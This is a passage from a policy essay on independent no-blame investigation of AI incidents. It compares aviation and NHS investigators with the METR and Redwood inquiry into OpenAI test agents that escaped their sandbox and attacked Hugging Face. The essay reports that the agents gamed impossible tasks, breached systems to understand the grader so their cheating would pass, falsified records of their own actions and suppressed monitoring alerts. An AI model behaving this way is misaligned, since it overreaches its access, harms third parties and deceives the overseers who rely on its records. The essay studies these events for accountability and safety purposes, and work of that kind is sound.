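The most practical proposal came earlier, in *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), which Macrae co-wrote. It proposes that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder, because without one a family whose care robot fails would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why. The box would continuously log what the robot's sensors detected, the commands sent to its motors, its battery level, network connection and position, and the high-level decisions of its AI. Like a flight recorder, it would overwrite older data.

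The worked example is a fictional elderly woman, Rose, who falls while standing on a chair to reach a kitchen cupboard. Her robot is supposed to call for help if she falls, but does not. The investigators interview Rose, her neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner, among others, and download the data from the robot's recorder. The data show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to sensors around the flat. The robot had been asking aloud for help with the connection, but Rose most likely did not understand the problem. The cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required, which had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. Rose had also forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked because it relied on the same hub.

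To connect these facts, the investigators use why-because analysis. For each suspected cause, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without it, and they draw the links that pass this test as a graph. The graph of Rose's accident has two separate outcomes, her fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm, and it shows that the robot did not cause the fall. The investigators recommend giving the robot a backup connection, reporting faults to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose, and no longer using the disinfectant.

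The recorder could show bad sensor data but would not have explained much of the accident. The investigators learned about the disinfectant by talking to the cleaner. The researchers invented the accident, so the example cannot show that investigators would find a cause nobody had planted. To test the method properly, they planned to stage three accidents with real robots: one in assisted living, one with an educational toy and one with an autonomous vehicle. Volunteers would play the people harmed, the witnesses and the investigators.

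Winfield and colleagues were less careful about independence than HSIB's designers were. They proposed a core team of five: an independent lead investigator, an independent expert on human-robot interaction, an independent expert on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. Two of the five would therefore come from organisations that the findings could embarrass. Investigators need the manufacturer's help, since crash investigators have had to get data from carmakers' proprietary recorders. But the manufacturer could supply data and advice without joining the team.

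They also expected the CQC and the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, to set up their own robot accident branches alongside one at HSIB. A branch at the CQC would put investigators inside a regulator, the arrangement that ministers have since abandoned for HSSIB.

### Reporting duties in Europe and inspectors for self-driving cars

An investigator also needs to hear about failures. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields, the normal deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. This falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then carries out its own investigation. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the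 system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The European Commission says the reporting duty is meant to detect risks early and to ensure accountability. A company therefore reports what went wrong to authorities whose task is partly to hold it responsible. If it fears a fine, it has an incentive to report the minimum and to investigate itself leniently. Michael Chatzipanagiotis criticised this approach in "Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act", a 2026 article in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* that draws on aviation. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), Chatzipanagiotis would separate reporting from liability and create independent investigation authorities.

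The Commission had said Article 73 would apply from August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Few other jurisdictions have a comparable rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 78 of 105 records on serious incident reporting recorded the absence of any rule. Only two of the UK's 44 provisions across the study's four areas of AI governance concerned incident reporting.

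The UK has legislated for no-blame investigation of one kind of AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to reduce risk, and their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The inspectors are a legal precedent for an AI investigator, but on that timetable they have no record yet to show how well one works.

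### HSSIB investigates AI scribes

HSSIB has been investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals since 6 August 2026. These AI tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes or letters. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, national bodies and others had raised possible safety problems. HSSIB found that hospitals were adopting the tools faster than anyone was working out the risks, and that most of the national literature was about efficiency. It also saw signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to rely on.

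HSSIB is examining a risk rather than responding to a single accident, and is focusing on acute hospital care for adults. It will look at how AVT has harmed or could harm patients, what the safety risks are, and how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable for its safety. The investigators will use an analysis framework developed for AI systems in general, and HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

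This approach suits the technology because HSSIB could wait a long time for an obvious accident. For example, a tool might leave the word "not" out of a note about an allergy, and a tired doctor might sign it. The harm might come months later in another department, where nobody would think to report it as an AI incident. The drawback is that investigators may have nothing like the second-by-second record of the Uber crash. That would make it harder to establish exactly what failed, and the report could end up with the vague recommendations that Hunt complained about. But Dash's objection to the corridor care report, that everyone already knew about the problem, hardly applies here.

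Existing regulation also leaves a gap. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* reported that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, had just published guidance on AVT. Some products fall outside the medical device rules if their makers intend them only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The clinician therefore has to catch any errors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that this kind of arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe.

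A single flaw could also affect many providers. HTN reported that NHS Midlands had bought one company's ambient voice technology for all 1,239 of the region's GP practices and for 15 NHS trusts. An investigation focused on hospitals will cover only part of such a product's use.

A month after the launch, an expert commission set up by the MHRA published its recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), Benneyworth said the AVT investigators would consider these recommendations as their work progressed. She particularly welcomed a proposal for the MHRA to guide manufacturers on human factors (how people use a product in practice) when designing and testing AI devices.

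### Whether developers would escape accountability

A nurse who confides in HSSIB may be risking her career, so promising not to blame her seems fair. The same promise seems much less fair when made to an AI developer, because the developer is a company with lawyers and may have made money from the decision that caused the harm.

Macrae proposes "active accountability", an idea he takes from the regulation scholar John Braithwaite. Investigators make organisations answerable for what they do next, by explaining the failure and recommending changes.

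Carmakers' responses to investigations have been discouraging. In 2016 a Tesla Model S controlled by its Autopilot driver-assistance system drove under the side of a truck, killing its driver. The NTSB investigated and made recommendations, but according to Macrae, Tesla did not acknowledge them. In 2018 a Model X on Autopilot drifted out of its lane and hit a barrier, killing its driver, and in 2019 a Model 3 crashed in the same way as the Model S. Uber responded to the Tempe investigation by promising a safety management system for its test vehicles within five years, about as long as Volvo, its manufacturing partner, expected to need to deploy self-driving cars on a large scale.

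Macrae took these responses as a sign that AI urgently needs better governance. They are also evidence against relying on active accountability alone. A duty to reply in writing, like the one in the 2022 Act, would have required Tesla to respond, but Uber could have met it by making the same five-year promise.

A better reply to the objection is that looking for blame often lets the developer off, because the search tends to end with the person nearest the incident, such as the operator in Tempe or the doctor who signed the note. Investigators who take a systems-based approach also ask who disabled the emergency brakes and who removed the second operator, which leads them to the company's managers. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes a similar position, pairing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety" with a "just culture" that balances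 learning against accountability. It also uses Boeing to show how a company's culture and decisions can lead to unsafe designs.

This works only if courts and regulators can still pursue the company on their own evidence. HSSIB's rules leave them free to do so, but generally keep its reports out of court. A patient suing a hospital can ask for the medical notes, but someone harmed by an AI product may have no account of what went wrong inside it except the investigator's report. For AI companies, aviation's looser rule on the use of reports therefore looks like the better one to copy.

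## What an investigator of AI developers would need

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. (Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) Many of the problems were impossible to solve as set, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

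OpenAI asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of that investigation in enough detail to show what an investigator with HSSIB's legal standing could have done differently. The comparison with HSSIB below is original, so its conclusions are arguments and not METR's findings.

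### What METR asked for and what it got

Soon after the break-in became public, METR set out what a thorough inquiry into such an incident would need (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR got some of this at OpenAI.

| What METR wanted for a full inquiry | What it got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, but not of the research prototype behind nearly all the rest |
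| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, covering a little over 90% of activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits |

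Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the investigation and published their report four weeks after agreeing terms. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had requested: whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. The report therefore answers the seven questions and has no list of recommendations.

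The inquiry was worth having even on these terms. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could pass off their cheating as honest work, but OpenAI was not using the check they were trying to get past. A company that only hid the answers better would have missed the cause, which is the kind of explanation Macrae wants investigators to find.

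### Hearing about it in time

HSSIB hears about risks from the CQC and the public, among others. People outside an AI developer can also be the first to notice a failure in its test systems, as the victim was in July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

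A legal deadline would have made little difference to that. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act normally allows 15 days for high-risk systems. These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, and OpenAI went public about a day after learning of it.

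The earlier warnings matter more, because a duty to report near misses could have alerted someone outside the company before the attack began. On 26 June agents obtained administrator access to a software repository inside OpenAI, and on 4 July their activity there caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, investigated, and approved a restart on 7 July. It later conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

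Whether a law covers near misses depends on how it defines an incident. SB 53, as enacted, counts loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious but injures nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed at length whether that provision applied.

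Ortega (2025) proposes a better definition in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened the argument. Agents gaining administrator access that nobody had given them would surely qualify. However, the proposal covers only systems already released to the public, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. Ortega accepts that developers could write such cases for internal systems too. An investigator would need that extension, since it would otherwise have received no report of this incident. The EU Act applies to systems used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari notes that the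 practical duties for such systems remain undeveloped.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, adds auditors. OpenAI and five other companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor works for the company that pays it and checks that company's controls against a standard. Neither the accord nor any of the three laws creates an independent no-blame investigator.

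### Choosing what to investigate

HSSIB chooses most of its own cases but can look at only a tiny share of what goes wrong. An AI investigator would have a more manageable number of incidents to consider. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. California alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but has publicly disclosed only 27. A small staff could read a summary of each incident before deciding which to investigate.

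OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the dates that the investigation covered. It chose 26 June as the start because agents first gained administrator access that day, and 13 July as the end because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are reasonable for an investigation of that attack, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. An investigator free to set the dates would have wanted to cover those earlier and later events too.

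An investigator would also have wanted to visit other developers. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, but their agreement did not let them ask whether the July incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI calls misaligned behaviour a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If so, one inquiry across several developers would be more useful than a separate one at each, much as HSSIB studies one risk in many hospitals. But because there are so few developers, readers could often guess which company an anonymous report described, and colleagues could guess which engineer was involved.

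### Access to records and models

HSSIB can demand documents and equipment from anyone who has them, whereas METR had to ask OpenAI for records, and what it learned depended heavily on what OpenAI supplied. The investigators began the first visit with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI later added roughly 200 more. OpenAI then calculated that these transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered that agents had falsified some records of their own actions only after OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. They found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, always as small tests that were easy to spot.

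OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice. But if it had stopped after the first visit, readers would have had a less detailed and partly wrong account, and nobody outside the company could have changed that.

Evidence also disappears quickly. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the compromised repository with a fresh copy, a sensible security measure that also erased the messages agents had left there. After the incident it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why investigators need to understand a model's reasons. If a model deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a simple filter that blocks the action may be enough, but a model that is deliberately evading control will get round it. The most direct way to tell the two apart is to put the model in similar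 situations and see what it does, which METR could not do with the prototype.

An AI investigator would need the power to order a developer to preserve its logs and a working copy of the model, and would need to be able to run that copy somewhere secure. It would also need to publish early findings. HSSIB expects its investigation of ambient voice technology to take about a year, and by then a developer may have replaced both the model and the systems around it.

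### Who decides what to publish

HSSIB must show a draft report to anyone the report could adversely affect, but then decides what to publish. OpenAI could redact anything not already public from the report by Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, on intellectual property grounds, while their private version had more than 100.

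Anthropic set different terms. It could veto an October review of part of its risk report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. Neither company seems to have abused its position, but readers have to take that largely on trust.

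Some secrecy is justified, because a full technical account of a break-in could help the next attacker and a developer's training methods are very valuable to its competitors. The investigator could put such material in a confidential annex, as long as the investigator decides what goes there. HSSIB's power to warn people about a serious and continuing danger would also be useful. The Decoder reported that the incident had compromised credentials on four other platforms besides Hugging Face, and their owners would have needed the details long before any report was ready.

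None of this works across borders without agreement between governments. HSSIB's powers apply only in England, and an investigator in London with the same powers could not enter OpenAI's offices in California. In aviation, Annex 13 sets out which country leads an investigation and gives the country that built the aircraft a right to take part. AI has no such treaty, so for now an American investigator could compel evidence from the leading American developers, while most others would have to rely on voluntary cooperation.

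### What protected testimony would have changed

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that the company "thwarted" the state's inquiry by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). California wants court-ordered changes and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and cites the independent report it "commissioned".

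A legal ban on disclosure like HSSIB's would probably have made little difference to the questions METR asked. Wijk and colleagues found the researchers forthcoming, and most of the questions concerned what the agents had done. Staff would have more to fear from questions about people, such as who approved the restart on 7 July, what they knew about the outage, and whether anyone had asked for a longer pause. The agreement left such questions out. An investigator who asked them in August would have been interviewing engineers whom the state might want as witnesses by the autumn. Those engineers would be in much the same position as HSSIB's tired surgeon, so the same promise of non-disclosure would make sense.

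Protecting the company is harder to justify. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint relies partly on what OpenAI chose to publish. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer whose disclosures are quoted in a lawsuit may publish less next time, but HSSIB's rules would not prevent this because they protect only what the investigator holds. The state's inquiry also appears to have revealed the figure of 80 incidents, which OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had not, and it is unclear how that figure would have been revealed if no-blame investigation had replaced enforcement.

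The Shoreham rulings suggest that the law should protect what staff tell investigators but leave the agents' transcripts available to courts and regulators, who could get them from the company anyway. Letting prosecutors read the transcripts will not make engineers speak less freely. But a company might respond by keeping fewer transcripts, much as the High Court feared that pilots would remove their cameras, so the law would also have to require developers to keep transcripts.

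California could still have sued under those rules, using OpenAI's records and public statements but not the investigators' interviews. Making the protection hold in the United States would take care, because a privilege created by one state may not bind a federal court.

The lawsuit also suggests that statutory powers may not be enough. California had subpoenas and, by its own account, got very little from them. The fine for ignoring an HSSIB notice is serious for a nurse or a hospital manager, but a large AI developer might treat it as a business expense. An AI investigator would need fast access to a judge who could order the company to comply, backed by penalties large enough to matter to the company.

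### Independence from developers as well as regulators

HSSIB is separate from the regulator, the CQC, so that staff will talk to it. METR is also separate from any regulator, but it depends on developers for access. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

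This frank admission is probably the report's best argument for a statute, because an investigator with a right of entry does not have to worry about being refused access in future.

METR's proposal is only a partial step toward independent investigation. Developers would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Companies could adopt this immediately, but they could also drop it after an embarrassing report. Chatzipanagiotis calls for independent investigation authorities, which would be closer to a transport safety board for AI.

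Such a board would also give politicians their own source of facts. When a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on agent attacks in September 2026, METR's president testified about the Hugging Face incident (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). After an air crash, senators can ask the NTSB, which has the legal right to examine the wreckage. However, public funding would make the board dependent on government, as HSSIB found when ministers tried to abolish it.

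### Who would do the work

At HSSIB, professional investigators lead and bring in clinicians as needed. Three AI researchers investigated at OpenAI, with many AI agents. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), far more than three people could read in six days, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

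Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages. They made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. One described a plainly deceptive act without saying that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

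An investigator should therefore have its own computing and use models from more than one developer, so that it does not rely on a model that may be at fault to draft its findings. This will be expensive, since the model use on this one case was worth $400,000, nearly a tenth of HSIB's initial budget of £3.5 million.

The team also needs people who know how organisations fail. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, so together the inquiries covered security and model behaviour. But none of METR's seven questions dealt with staffing, workload or pressure to finish the tests. Accident investigators routinely ask about these things, and someone from HSSIB or the NTSB could do so without knowing how to train a model.

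### Advice or orders

HSSIB can only make recommendations, but the agency Ortega proposes would investigate the cause of an incident and could then require every relevant developer to improve its security and safety procedures.

There is a good case for making an investigator's recommendations binding. If a recommendation is voluntary, a developer that delays its tests to make them safer may lose ground to competitors that ignore it. After the break-in, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. METR's agreement did not allow it to assess those plans, and OpenAI's promises do not bind anyone else. California is asking a judge to order changes, but that is slow and would cover only one company.

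Having the same agency interview the engineers would create much the same conflict that the CQC could not resolve when ministers wanted it to absorb HSSIB. Ortega justifies the proposal partly by comparison with aviation, but aviation divides these powers between the NTSB, which investigates and recommends, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which makes the rules.

A recent case shows that that division can work well, but slowly. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's final report made 50 recommendations, none of them binding. When a bill in the House of Representatives fell short of them in February 2026, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly criticized its "watered-down" requirements (The Independent, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down' after 67 deaths*, 2026). In a March statement, the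 NTSB (2026) said a revised text would require the government departments concerned to act. The NTSB backed the new version, although most of the victims' families wanted tougher requirements (Funk, *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill*, 2026).

An investigator without binding powers helped to rewrite a bill, partly because it was free to criticise bills publicly. But this came 14 months after the crash, when the bill was not yet law, and AI developers will change their systems in less time than that.

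The better arrangement is to keep the investigator's recommendations advisory and give a separate regulator the power to turn them into orders, within days if AI agents are still running outside human control. Developers would have to publish their replies within weeks. Because there are so few developers, the investigator could follow up with each one to check what it had done, which HSSIB could never do for every hospital in England. Ortega's agency could be the regulator, provided that somebody else did the interviews.
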